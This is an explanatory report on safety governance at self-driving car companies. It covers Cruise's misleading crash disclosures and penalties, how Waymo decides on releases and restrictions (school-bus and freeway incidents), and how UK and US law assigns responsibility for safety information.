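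The two conclusions overlap only partly, because Quinn Emanuel considered what many employees had tried to do across several briefings, while the criminal charge concerned a written report. The prosecutors accepted that technical problems had kept NHTSA from seeing the dragging during its briefing, and that Cruise had sent the agency the full video the same day. Under federal law, a company can also be guilty because of what an employee did on its behalf, even if its senior leaders did not plan to deceive anyone.

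Cruise's admission of intent is stronger evidence about the written report than Quinn Emanuel's conclusion that intent was not proven. The firm was working for both Cruise and General Motors, and Local News Matters reported that it had represented GM in other matters. Cruise had a reason to settle even if it thought it could defend itself, because a conviction would have been worse. But admitting intent was still a serious step, since Cruise had relied on the firm's conclusion a few months earlier.

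The evidence that Cruise knowingly misled the public is even stronger. Its leaders conceded to Quinn Emanuel that they had never told the media about the dragging. The video they showed reporters stopped just before the Cruise car hit the pedestrian. The leaders said they had believed the company owed less disclosure to reporters than to regulators.

They may well have wanted to correct the reports that blamed their car for the first impact, but they already knew about the dragging when they decided to leave the company's public statement unchanged. Letting people believe an account they knew left out the worst part was enough to knowingly mislead the public, even if they invented nothing.

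### What the authorities punished

The five completed actions against Cruise covered different parts of its conduct, and none of them covered the decision to keep the fleet running.

| Action | How the car behaved | The refusal to ground the fleet | What Cruise disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMV suspension | Yes | No | Yes |
| Recall | Yes | No | No |
| CPUC settlement, $112,500 | No | No | Yes |
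| NHTSA consent order, $1.5 million | No | No | Yes |
| Prosecutors' agreement, $500,000 | No | No | Yes |

The three payments total $2,112,500, all for incomplete or false disclosure. SFist put Cruise's settlement with the injured woman at $8 million, nearly four times as much.

If Vogt had given every agency a complete account on October 3, none of the three payments would have had a basis, even if he had kept the cars running. The DMV could still have suspended the permits, because it had separately found the cars unsafe. But none of the authorities cited a rule requiring Cruise to ground its fleet after a serious crash, or even to consider doing so.

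Regulators have good reason to punish poor disclosure severely. They rely on the company for video and data, so a company that withholds the worst part of a crash also delays any decision to stop its cars. A safety officer inside Cruise could have used the same information the same morning, but the penalties mainly gave the company a reason to file better reports and little reason to let a safety officer act.

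None of the official documents names a safety officer or requires Cruise to appoint one with stated powers. The DMV wanted the deficiencies corrected, the CPUC wanted crash data, and NHTSA wanted benchmarks and regular meetings. An agency could have asked Cruise to identify who could halt the fleet and who could overrule that person, even if it reasonably left the design of management to the company.

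### Who left Cruise

Vogt resigned as chief executive in November 2023, and his co-founder Daniel Kan, the chief product officer, resigned a day later. In December Cruise dismissed nine executives and cut about a quarter of its staff, according to Claims Journal (2024). The nine included West, Jeff Bleich and David Estrada.

Cruise told its staff that the dismissals included leaders from legal, government affairs, commercial operations, and safety and systems. It didn't publicly explain what each person had done wrong. The safety leaders may have helped prepare the incomplete briefings, or Cruise may have lost confidence in their engineering decisions. It is also unknown whether any of them had raised the question of grounding the fleet.

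That uncertainty could discourage a safety officer. Employees who saw safety leaders lose their jobs after the crash might conclude that they would share the blame for a decision they had no power to make. Cruise could have reduced this risk by explaining which failures led to the dismissals and stating publicly that nobody had been punished for suggesting a shutdown.

Vogt and West, two of the people who had made or defended Cruise's main decisions, had left by the end of the year. Leaving harmed them personally far more than any official action did. But replacing the people who refused a request does not change who has the authority to refuse later requests.

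### Steve Kenner's appointment

In February 2024 Cruise hired Steve Kenner as chief safety officer. He had nearly four decades of experience in engineering and vehicle safety, including as Ford's global director of automotive safety, and had also worked at Uber and Aurora. He came to Cruise from Kodiak, a self-driving truck company, where he had defined the safety case for driverless operation.

Kenner was to oversee Cruise's "safety management systems and operations" and work in "direct partnership" with its board. He reported to Glidden, the president and chief administrative officer, who had previously been GM's general counsel.

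When Cruise announced the recall, it said its permanent chief safety officer would report directly to the chief executive. By February it had no chief executive, and Kenner reported to Glidden, who led the company with Mo Elshenawy, the president and chief technology officer. This had the advantage of keeping Kenner independent of the person in charge of the software. But Glidden, a former general counsel, might give a lot of weight to the company's legal exposure when deciding how to handle a warning.

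Glidden might nevertheless have been quicker than Vogt to support a shutdown. He had to persuade regulators that Cruise had changed, and another serious crash would have ruined that effort. At the February hearing he told Mason that the company wanted to be "transparent and totally candid" with the commission.

Kenner's link to the board could have let him bypass Glidden, but Cruise did not specify whether Kenner could call a board meeting, speak to directors without Glidden present, or appeal a decision to keep the cars running. "Partnership" could mean any of those rights or just regular presentations to the board.

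No public evidence shows that Kenner could stop operations alone. Elshenawy called safety governance "a critical gating factor" in the return to service, which suggests that Cruise intended some form of release approval. He did not say whether he and Glidden would need Kenner's signature to proceed. GM had used similar language about safety and expansion before the crash, but the cars were still on the road on October 3.

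Kenner also represented the company publicly. Chapman (2024), in *NHTSA*, quoted him as chief safety officer when the agency announced its consent order. A safety officer who helps repair relations with a regulator gains some influence inside the company, since his resignation would embarrass it, but he does not gain a written right to ground the fleet.

### The end of the robotaxi service

Cruise never resumed driverless rides for the public, but it began returning to the roads in spring 2024 with human-driven cars in Arizona. It then resumed testing there in autonomous mode with safety drivers, and later planned to bring supervised cars back to Mountain View and Sunnyvale in California (Transport Topics, *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*).

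On December 10, 2024, GM announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi work, citing growing competition and the considerable time and money needed to expand the business. GM had invested more than $10 billion in Cruise since buying it in 2016. It planned to combine Cruise's engineers with its own and focus on driver assistance for privately owned cars.

GM did not give the crash or the regulators' actions as its reason for closing the service. The company was already losing large amounts of money on Cruise before October 2023, so it might have closed the service anyway. But the crash had left Cruise without driverless passengers for more than a year while Waymo expanded, which made catching up more expensive. Pausing for a few days from October 3 would have cost Cruise very little by comparison, although it would not have prevented the damage from the incomplete briefings.

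GM's decision also meant that Cruise never ran a driverless passenger service under its new safety arrangements. Kenner was in the job for ten months before the announcement, and there is no public record of him ordering a halt or of anyone overruling him.

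## Waymo and Tesla in 2025 and 2026

Waymo kept expanding while Cruise's driverless cars were off the road. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a Senate committee in *Written Testimony* (2026) that Waymo was giving more than 400,000 driverless rides a week by February 2026. Waymo has published more than Uber or Cruise did about who makes its safety decisions, and two of its recall filings identify which committees acted and when.

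Waymo's cars illegally passed stopped school buses in 2025 and 2026, and in 2026 they also drove into freeway construction zones. An internal safety committee restricted freeway driving in April 2026 and again in May. But when a Texas school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were boarding buses, the company refused.

### How Waymo approves new software

Waymo judges each major software release against twelve criteria, which Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), all Waymo employees, set out in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*. They fall roughly into three groups:

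- Six concern driving. Waymo compares the software's predicted crash rate with that of human drivers, and tests how well it avoids crashes that other people start. It also examines behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists, situations likely to cause severe injury, compliance with traffic law, and how often the cars stop improperly or hold up other vehicles.
- Three concern engineering: the analysis of hazards, checks that the system meets its requirements, and cybersecurity.
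- Three concern known and emerging problems. Staff rate each bug by the worst harm it could plausibly cause, track any risk above "very low" until someone resolves it, and monitor the cars already in service.

Waymo did not publish the targets, so outsiders cannot tell how many traffic violations it would accept in a new release. A poor result on one criterion does not automatically block a release. However, Favarò and colleagues write, without giving examples, that single events have blocked an entire deployment and restricted one already under way.

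The decision passes through three levels:

1. Each criterion has an owner, who recommends a target and later writes a report on how the new software performed.
2. The Safety Framework Steering Committee, a group of senior technical and management leaders, weighs the twelve reports and drafts a recommendation.
3. The Safety Board approves the targets in advance and then decides on the release. It can attach conditions, such as a cap on the fleet's mileage, a limit on how much of that mileage each city gets, or a gradual rollout.

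The Safety Board therefore makes the final decision on releases. In 2020 it consisted of executives from safety, engineering and product, according to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020). Peña testified that it now has three members: the chief safety officer, the chief product officer and one of the company's two chief executives.

Peña told the Senate that he, the chief product officer and the chief executive decide on releases "together", but Waymo has not published a voting rule for their board. He can block any release if the board must be unanimous, but the other two can outvote him if two votes are enough. He also did not tell the Senate whom he reports to.

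Waymo's chief safety officer is one of the people who decide, and he attends the meeting by right. Even without a veto, that is more authority than Cruise's safety staff are known to have had in October 2023, when they raised grounding the fleet with two executives, who refused.

Waymo also keeps some of the checking separate from the work being checked. A team led by certified safety experts, who did not develop or run the release process, writes the safety case, and another internal reviewer checks it for bias. TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, has audited Waymo's approach to the safety case. Favarò and colleagues describe the internal reviewers as providing assurance and do not mention any power to stop a release.

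A different part of the organisation monitors cars already on the road. Under the twelfth criterion, staff evaluate new dangers for "immediate action", which can include suspending all or part of the service. Waymo's recall filings show a Field Safety Committee making decisions of this kind. The filings do not list the committee's members or identify Peña as one.

### School buses in Austin

Texas drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and stay stopped until the signals end. In August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method of predicting other road users' intentions. Most of the fleet had it by mid-September.

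The new method interacted badly with an older feature that kept Waymo's cars from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. Waymo told NHTSA in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that a car waiting for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was in the way and drive on while the stop arm was still out. Waymo did not link this fault to its release criteria. But one criterion counts delays to other vehicles against a release and another counts traffic violations, so a change that reduces delays can increase violations.

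Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on September 22, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then passed it. Staff recognised only later that this was the start of a pattern. Waymo counted 12 citations for the same behaviour between September 25 and November 14.

In Atlanta, a Waymo car drove around a stopped bus while children were getting off, and news coverage led NHTSA to open an investigation on October 17. Because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week, NHTSA thought similar incidents were highly likely to have happened already.

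Waymo's engineers identified the fault that month. On October 30 the Field Safety Committee decided to send out a hotfix outside the normal release schedule and to start analysing the risk the behaviour posed. The cars received the new software between November 5 and November 17. Waymo's account mentions no restriction on the cars in the meantime. The last of the 12 citations was for an event two weeks after the committee's decision.

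Waymo has not explained how the hotfix fits its approval process. Peña later told the Senate that Waymo reviews every software update through the three levels before issuing it. The recall filing attributes the hotfix to the Field Safety Committee and first mentions the Safety Board on December 2. The board may have approved the hotfix without Waymo recording it in the filing, or the committee may have had authority to act alone in urgent cases.

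On November 20 the Austin Independent School District sent Waymo a letter listing 19 times its cars had illegally passed school buses since the start of the school year. One car drove past a bus "only moments after a student crossed", according to the letter, which BGR quoted in *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. The district asked Waymo to stop operating when students usually board and leave buses.

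Four days later Tanya Topka, who ran NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it had done so or planned to. In the same email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), she asked whether Waymo had a software fix and would file a recall for it. She did not tell the company to stop the cars.

The district said Waymo refused its request. CBT News reported in *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school-bus passings in Texas* that the company did not explain why. It is not publicly known who made the decision or whether the Field Safety Committee considered it.

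Waymo had a case for refusing. It had just finished installing a fix on every affected car, and none of the cars had hit anyone while passing a bus. Human drivers also pass school buses illegally, so switching passengers from Waymos to ordinary taxis would not necessarily have made the children safer.

But nobody could yet know whether the fix worked. A pause of a few hours on school days in one city would have been a small loss for Waymo, and the company could have ended it after watching its cars, with safety drivers on board, meet enough buses. Waymo's own paper lists partial suspension among the possible responses to a new danger.

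On December 2 the Safety Board reviewed the problem, including figures on how often human drivers pass school buses, and decided on a recall. Waymo filed it on December 10 for 3,067 vehicles. All of them already had the new software, so the recall took no cars off the road.

By late January 2026 the district had documented 23 passings, some of them after the recall, and had repeated its request to Waymo, according to Education Week (2026). Schools in Atlanta had made the same request. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports six recorded violations there.

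### A wrong answer from Michigan

At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026, a school bus was picking up students on East Oltorf Street in Austin, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped for it. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is the source for the events that follow.

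Three human drivers passed the bus while the Waymo car waited. The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth driver passed. Then a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Another human driver followed it.

The January case had a different cause from the one Waymo described in its recall. The hotfix was for software that drove on because it calculated that the car was obstructing traffic. On January 12 the car stopped and sent a request for help, and a human assistant gave the wrong answer. The NTSB has not explained why. Possible reasons include a poor picture, too little time or inadequate training.

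This strengthens the school district's case, because a pause during loading hours would have kept the car away from the bus whatever caused the error, while a software fix works only against a cause that engineers have found.

Two days later a Waymo car passed a bus on a special-needs route. The NTSB opened an investigation on January 23. Its March 2026 account is preliminary and gives no probable cause, but the agency intends to issue safety recommendations. NHTSA opened a separate investigation in January after a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California.

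On November 6, 2026, NHTSA closed its first school bus investigation and opened a recall query, a review of whether an earlier recall fixed the problem. The query covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after November 17, 2025, the date on which Waymo said every car had the fix, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). NHTSA did not publish the total. It will also look for the causes of the later incidents, and it has not yet found that the recall failed.

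Waymo says it has had no school bus citations since March 2026. This could well be consistent with NHTSA's count if most of the later incidents happened in the winter. The lack of citations would then be good evidence that Waymo eventually got the problem under control, though the summer holidays account for part of the gap and not every illegal passing leads to a citation. That timing would also mean that many of the incidents happened in the months just after the district asked for a pause.

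### What Peña said and what he decided

Peña announced the school bus recall on December 5, 2025. "Holding the highest safety standards means recognizing when our behavior should be better," he said in a statement that The Washington Times carried, adding that "we have made the decision" to file a recall. The Safety Board had made that decision three days earlier. If the board then had the same three members he described in his testimony two months later, he was one of the people who made it.

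On February 4, 2026, he appeared before the Senate commerce committee, less than two weeks after the NTSB opened its investigation. His written testimony does not mention school buses. He described Waymo's approval process and its crash record, and warned that Chinese competitors were expanding quickly. He also asked Congress for a national law on self-driving vehicles that would require manufacturers to document a safety case. He did not ask for any rule about the powers of a company's safety staff.

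Peña was speaking for Waymo on these occasions, so his statements are weak evidence of what he argued for inside the company. The same is true of Nat Beuse's public defence of Uber. Peña's seat on the Safety Board is better evidence of his authority, but Waymo has published no minutes or votes, and there is no public example of him blocking a release over his colleagues' objections.

Representing the company may also make it harder for a safety officer to judge it. In 2025 Peña promoted the release criteria in Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* as a way to help officials and the public understand what "safe enough" looks like. After that, a decision to halt the service would have embarrassed him as well as the company. But because he had staked his reputation on the process, he also had a reason to make it work.

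NHTSA addressed its school bus questions to Matthew Schwall, Waymo's director of safety and incident management, rather than to Peña. Schwall received both Topka's email and the agency's formal request for information, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). His title suggests that he was closer than Peña to the daily handling of incidents, but neither document describes his authority.

### Freeway construction zones

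Waymo started offering freeway rides in California in November 2025. On April 11, 2026, one of its cars drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone on a Phoenix freeway, and five more cases occurred on April 19. The Field Safety Committee began a series of meetings the next day and restricted freeway driving until Waymo had improved how its cars learned of closures and responded to them. These dates come from Waymo's second recall filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which does not specify whether the April restriction applied outside Phoenix.

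On May 18 seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. The software had failed to recognise the construction zone in some cases and had given too much weight to avoiding another hazard in others. The committee met the next day and again restricted freeway driving, this time until engineers had found and addressed the causes. Waymo paused freeway rides across the country, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026).

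This is the clearest case so far of a self-driving company's internal safety body stopping part of a commercial service. Nobody had been hurt, and the committee acted without waiting for a full explanation or, as far as the filing shows, asking the Safety Board for permission. Robbie Miller had suggested in his email to Uber's executives that Waymo would ground its fleet over a serious incident, and Waymo's 2026 filing documents two partial groundings.

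It is harder to explain why the committee did not do the same for school buses. In both cases the cars had repeatedly broken a safety rule without hitting anyone. Crashes at freeway speeds are more likely to be fatal, and construction crews work with little protection. Leaving the freeways was also easier, because the cars could still reach most destinations on surface streets. But a child stepping out from behind a bus is about as vulnerable as a road worker, and the district had asked for a pause of only a few hours a day.

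The Safety Board reviewed the freeway problem later, on June 1, and asked for more information. On June 8 it decided on a recall, which covered 3,871 vehicles. On June 16 Waymo began installing new software that recognised construction zones better, gave them higher priority and slowed the car when it detected one. The software also gave remote assistants more ways to help a car that had entered a zone.

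Waymo told NHTSA that it began to resume freeway operations on June 25, but Sataua dates the return of freeway rides to late July. Waymo may have run the cars without passengers for the first few weeks, though neither account explains the difference. The filing does not name the person or committee that let the cars back onto the freeways.

On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back the traffic behind them, a procedure called a traffic break. The June software was supposed to improve the cars' behaviour around construction zones and emergency vehicles inside them.

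On November 11 the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The department found that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety", which allowed it to act immediately. It said the cars had kept entering construction zones despite changes Waymo made after May. The ban will last until Waymo shows that its cars detect and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

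The DMV's order applied only in California, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, but Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides everywhere else too. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026) in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. It continued to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, and its service on surface streets did not change.

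In May the Field Safety Committee acted within a day. In November six days passed between the construction-zone entries and the DMV's order, and the news accounts do not describe any restriction by Waymo before the order. Waymo has not said publicly who decided on the second nationwide pause. The committee may have ordered it, or executives may have thought it unwise to keep driving on Arizona's freeways after California had called the same cars a hazard.

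| Date | Decision | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| October 30, 2025 | Send out the school bus hotfix | Field Safety Committee |
| After November 20, 2025 | Refuse the Austin district's request for a pause | Not public |
| December 2, 2025 | Recall the school bus software | Safety Board |
| April 2026 | Restrict freeway driving | Field Safety Committee |
| May 19, 2026 | Restrict freeway driving again | Field Safety Committee |
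| June 8, 2026 | Recall the freeway software | Safety Board |
| June 25, 2026 | Begin returning to freeways | Not public |
| November 2026 | Stop freeway rides outside California | Not public |

Every name in the table comes from a recall filing. Waymo has not published a similar account of its decisions to keep cars on the road or return them to service. Those decisions matter just as much, because a committee that can impose a restriction has much less power if someone else can lift it a few weeks later. The Safety Board outranks the committee on new releases. It can presumably overrule the committee on restrictions too, but Waymo has not confirmed this.

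### The crash statistics

Waymo defends its service with its crash record. Over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, it reports 82% fewer crashes causing injury than comparable human drivers would have had, 95% fewer causing serious injury or death, and 93% fewer injuring pedestrians. In his testimony, Peña also cited a study with the insurer Swiss Re of Waymo's first 25 million miles. The study estimated that Waymo's software had reduced bodily injury claims by 92% and property damage claims by 88%.

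These differences are large, and they were measured over far more than the five million miles Cruise had driven by October 2023. They are a strong argument against grounding Waymo's whole fleet, because more people would probably be hurt if its passengers went back to human drivers.

Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Fortune that Waymo's software and vehicles are constantly changing, so it is difficult to draw firm conclusions from past miles. For example, Waymo's fleet had passed 100 million miles by July 2025, before the software release that introduced the school bus fault. At two million miles a week, the cars drove roughly 18 million more between mid-September, when most of them had the faulty software, and November 17, when the last of them received the fix. Anyone who judged the new software by the whole record would have been judging mostly older versions.

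Crash statistics also leave out near misses. Waymo reported no collisions in the school bus cases covered by its recall or in the November freeway incidents. The cars could have passed hundreds of school buses without changing the percentages, as long as they didn't hit anyone.

Waymo's record therefore supports suspending service in some places better than suspending it everywhere. The company can keep running a service that is safer than human driving on most streets while withdrawing it from places where its cars are known to drive dangerously, as it did on freeways in May. Its crash record did not justify refusing to do the same around Austin's school buses.

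### Tesla

Tesla also runs a robotaxi service in Austin. It is unclear whether anyone at Tesla has a formal share in approving releases, as Peña does, or whether a safety committee can restrict the cars. Javier Medrano, a former test manager at Tesla, sued the company in 2026, but his claims are only allegations.

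## Laws that place safety duties on companies and named people

None of the official actions against Cruise identified a person who had to answer for safety. The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* lets ministers require a self-driving vehicle company to nominate an individual responsible for the information it gives the government. That individual can go to prison if the company gives false safety information or withholds what it must disclose.

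The Act followed a four-year review by the official law reform bodies for England and Wales and for Scotland. According to the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024), they found that existing offences, such as fraud and corporate manslaughter, left gaps. The government would depend heavily on what companies told it about their vehicles, so the Act created new offences for misleading it.

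### The nominated individual

Every vehicle that Britain authorises to drive itself must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company or person responsible for how it drives. If the vehicle can travel without anyone on board in charge, the government can also require a licensed operator to oversee its journeys and deal with problems. Ministers can require the entity and the operator to share safety information routinely, and can send notices demanding particular documents or an interview with an employee.

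The nominated individual answers for this information. The person must agree to the nomination, and the rules must specify when it ends, for example when the person moves to another company. The Act does not set a minimum rank. In *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025), a call for evidence that opened in December 2025, the Department for Transport said it expected companies to nominate "a senior person".

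The role of nominated individual gives no power over the vehicles. The same person may also be a safety officer with stop authority, but only if the company arranges it.

| Offence | Who can commit it | Longest prison term | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving false or misleading safety information, or failing to provide required safety information | The company | 5 years | The company took all reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence |
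| Destroying, suppressing or altering required safety information to prevent accurate disclosure | Anyone | 5 years | None specified, but the prosecutor must prove intent |
| Failing to comply with a notice, or answering it falsely | The company, or an individual whom the notice identifies | 2 years | Due diligence for the company; a reasonable excuse for an individual who fails to attend or answer |
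| Committing either of the first two offences in a way that hides a heightened risk, followed by a death or serious injury from that risk | Whoever committed the earlier offence | 14 years | The earlier offence no longer had a significant effect on the risk |

A company can be fined but not imprisoned. The prison terms matter because nominated individuals and senior managers can share its guilt. When a company gives false information, withholds required information or fails to comply with a notice, its nominated individual automatically commits the same offence unless they prove that they personally took all reasonable precautions. The company's own defence does not protect them. A senior manager is guilty only if they consented to the offence or connived in it.

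It is less clear whether a nominated individual could face the 14-year offence. The Act's wording seems to allow it, but the government's notes describe the company as committing that offence when it arises from false or withheld information.

### If the Act had applied to Cruise

Suppose the Act had applied in San Francisco on October 3, 2023, with British officials in NHTSA's place. Cruise briefed NHTSA that day without mentioning that its car had dragged the pedestrian, and it left the dragging out of its written report.

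The company would have been the easiest to charge. A prosecutor would need to prove that Cruise gave the government misleading information, and that the truth would have changed a reasonable observer's view of how safely its cars drove. The second would be easy to prove, because a car that drives off with someone underneath it might do so again. The prosecutor would not have to prove that anyone meant to deceive, whereas the American charge that Cruise later admitted required intent.

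The written report would be better evidence than the briefings, where the video connection kept failing. Cruise could reply that it had sent the full video about an hour before the report, which might persuade a jury that the two together were not misleading. But if the rules required a written account of what happened after the impact, as NHTSA's did, leaving it out would be an offence in itself. Cruise would then have to prove due diligence, even though an engineer had reported before dawn that the car moved a second time, and the paralegal who drafted the report said he did not know about the dragging.

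The prosecutor could also charge the person Cruise had nominated, without proving that this person had read the report or knew about the dragging. The nominee would have a plausible defence if they had insisted that an engineer check every crash report and colleagues had ignored the rule, but probably not if they had accepted Cruise's actual procedure for the ten-day report, in which the paralegal alone decided whether there was anything new to add.

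Kyle Vogt and Gil West would have been harder to convict. They knew about the dragging by early morning, but the prosecutor would have had to prove that they agreed to mislead the government or knowingly let it happen. They also chose not to correct the public statement, but that statement was made to the media, and these offences do not cover statements to the media. Cruise's plan to show officials the full video would also have helped their defence. A lawyer who approved reports but had no significant part in running the company or its cars might not count as a senior manager.

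The 14-year offence would not cover the woman's injuries, because they happened before the briefings. It might have applied if another Cruise car had dragged someone in the following weeks while officials still lacked the full account.

Vogt and West could have described the fault fully and refused to ground the fleet without committing an offence under any of these provisions. But the Act lets ministers suspend an authorisation while they investigate a suspicion that a vehicle no longer drives safely and legally, so the government could then have stopped the cars.

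### How far the Act is in force

Nobody can face these charges until the government brings Part 1 of the Act, which contains them, into force. In June 2026 the official text still marked all of Part 1 as "prospective". Ministers also cannot authorise any vehicle until Parliament has approved a statement of safety principles. The roads minister, Simon Lightwood, said in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) that the government planned to put the statement before Parliament in 2027. The government expects to complete the whole framework by late 2027, according to *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses, Department for Transport* (2026), Beyond the Vote's summary of his letter to a parliamentary committee.

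Other parts of the Act start sooner. Changes extending existing offences, including tampering, to driving software took effect in January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force*. A permit scheme for automated passenger services followed on May 15. Restrictions on marketing a vehicle as self-driving begin in January 2027, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026). Companies can use the passenger permits for trials, so some could carry passengers before the law requires anyone to answer personally for their safety information.

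### Reporting a defect to the US government

American law does not require a vehicle company to nominate anyone in this way, but it offers money and some protection to employees who report defects. The Motor Vehicle Safety Whistleblower Act of 2015 gave NHTSA 18 months to write detailed rules. The agency took about nine years, issuing the final rules in December 2024.

Any current or former employee or contractor of a vehicle manufacturer, parts supplier or dealership can qualify for a whistleblower award, according to NHTSA. The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Life Is a Highway* explains that they must volunteer original information about a defect, a failure to meet a safety standard, or a breach of the duty to notify or report to the agency. If the information leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the government may pay them 10% to 30% of what it collects. Cruise paid NHTSA $1.5 million over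 its incomplete crash reports, so an employee who had exposed the omission might have received $150,000 to $450,000.

Under NHTSA's whistleblower rules, a chief safety officer who learns of a defect through the job can report it and seek an award. The US Securities and Exchange Commission restricts awards for company officers and compliance staff who report financial wrongdoing. NHTSA decided against a similar exclusion because these people may learn important safety information that the agency might not otherwise receive, according to Covington's *NHTSA Publishes Whistleblower Program Final Rule* (2024).

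However, NHTSA may refuse to pay an award to someone who otherwise qualifies. The National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group that contributed to the rules, objected to this and said it was unclear how the requirement to report internally first applies to compliance officers. Employees generally have to use their company's reporting system before they can claim an award, if that system protects them from retaliation. There are exceptions, including when they reasonably believe the company already knows. The teams that reported the dragging to Cruise's executives could probably have relied on that exception.

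A separate federal law forbids these companies from firing or otherwise punishing an employee for giving defect information to the employer or to NHTSA. An employee who is punished for this has 180 days to file a complaint with the Department of Labor and may win reinstatement and back pay. The law does not exclude employees whose job is to report problems.

These protections cover some warnings more clearly than others. A Cruise employee could have reported the software's response to the collision and the missing details in the crash reports. Robbie Miller's complaints to Uber's executives about poorly vetted drivers and unread incident records are harder to describe as vehicle defects, as is Uber's decision to remove the second person from its test cars. Even a report that clearly qualifies does not stop a vehicle, because NHTSA still has to investigate or persuade the company to act.

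### The NTSB's request and the bill in Congress

In 2019 the NTSB asked NHTSA to require safety self-assessments and evaluate them, but they were still voluntary in May 2026. In January 2025 NHTSA proposed a different programme, AV STEP, which would also be voluntary. Independent assessors would examine the safety cases and safety management systems of companies that joined.

The main proposal in Congress, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, would require a company to prepare a safety case for its driving system and submit it to NHTSA. This would meet the NTSB's request for mandatory submissions, and a safety case should contain far more evidence than the self-assessments do. But according to Smart Cities Dive, companies could certify their own safety cases, and self-certification falls short of the evaluation that the NTSB wanted before testing began.

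According to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*, the bill would be the first federal law dedicated to the safety of self-driving vehicles, and regulators would have to write a new kind of safety standard to carry it out. The Lobby News' tracker *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026) records that a House subcommittee sent the bill to the full committee on February 10, 2026, by 12 votes to 11. It shows no vote by the full House.

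News coverage of the bill describes the safety case but does not mention a requirement for a responsible officer. A safety case could identify who has the authority to ground the fleet, but its usual purpose is to show that the vehicles are safe enough to run.

The bill would also override state laws on self-driving vehicles, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). Depending on the final wording, companies could gain a single national standard, and California could lose some of its stricter requirements.

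### California's rules and the Teamsters' lawsuit

California's 2026 rules already require a safety case that describes the company's safety management system. The DMV may consult outside experts when it reviews the safety case, according to Sidley. If a company's safety officer can only give advice, an expert could ask why, but the rules do not require the company to give that officer more authority.

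The rules also give the department more information that does not depend on a company's judgement of its own safety. Since July 1, police officers have been able to issue the manufacturer a Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance when a self-driving vehicle breaks a traffic law. Companies must also report more about collisions and supply mileage data, according to the California DMV, so officials can compare the number of crashes with the distance driven. A safety officer who wants to delay an expansion could cite the notices, which would make it harder for colleagues to dismiss the concern as excessive caution.

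Short of a suspension, the department can also limit a fleet's speed or the weather in which it operates. These limits may be easier to impose because the company can keep operating.

The most disputed change lets companies test and eventually deploy self-driving trucks weighing more than 10,000 pounds, which California had previously banned. Teamsters California (2026), a union body that includes truck drivers, sued the DMV on August 5, alleging that the agency had circumvented its legal duties. *Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) reports that the suit names several state agencies. Testing still went ahead, and *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules* (Lockridge, 2026) reported later that month that Aurora and Kodiak were among the first companies approved.

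In *Teamsters built union on innovation but now they're suing to stop it* (2026), Mark Dalton of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, accused the union of obstructing new technology. The Teamsters have jobs to protect, which is a reason to check their safety claims carefully, but their motives don't affect whether the department followed the law. If a court threw out the whole set of rules, California would lose the new safety case requirement along with the truck permits.

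### Scapegoats and candour

Britain's approach might let a company nominate somebody with little influence, who would take the blame while more powerful people decided what to disclose. After the Tempe crash, only the safety driver received a criminal sentence.

Fear of prosecution could also make employees less open with one another. On the night of the San Francisco crash, a Cruise engineer told colleagues in a chat channel that the car had kept driving. An engineer who expected a prosecutor to read that message might have called a lawyer first, which would have delayed the safety team's learning of it.

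The Department for Transport argues that making a designated person responsible for disclosures "engenders a culture of accountability". It says the rules on when a nomination ends protect against unfair blame. The offences cover false or missing information, so a nominated individual is usually safest telling the government more. Someone who accurately reports a dangerous fault commits no offence under these provisions, even if the company caused the fault.

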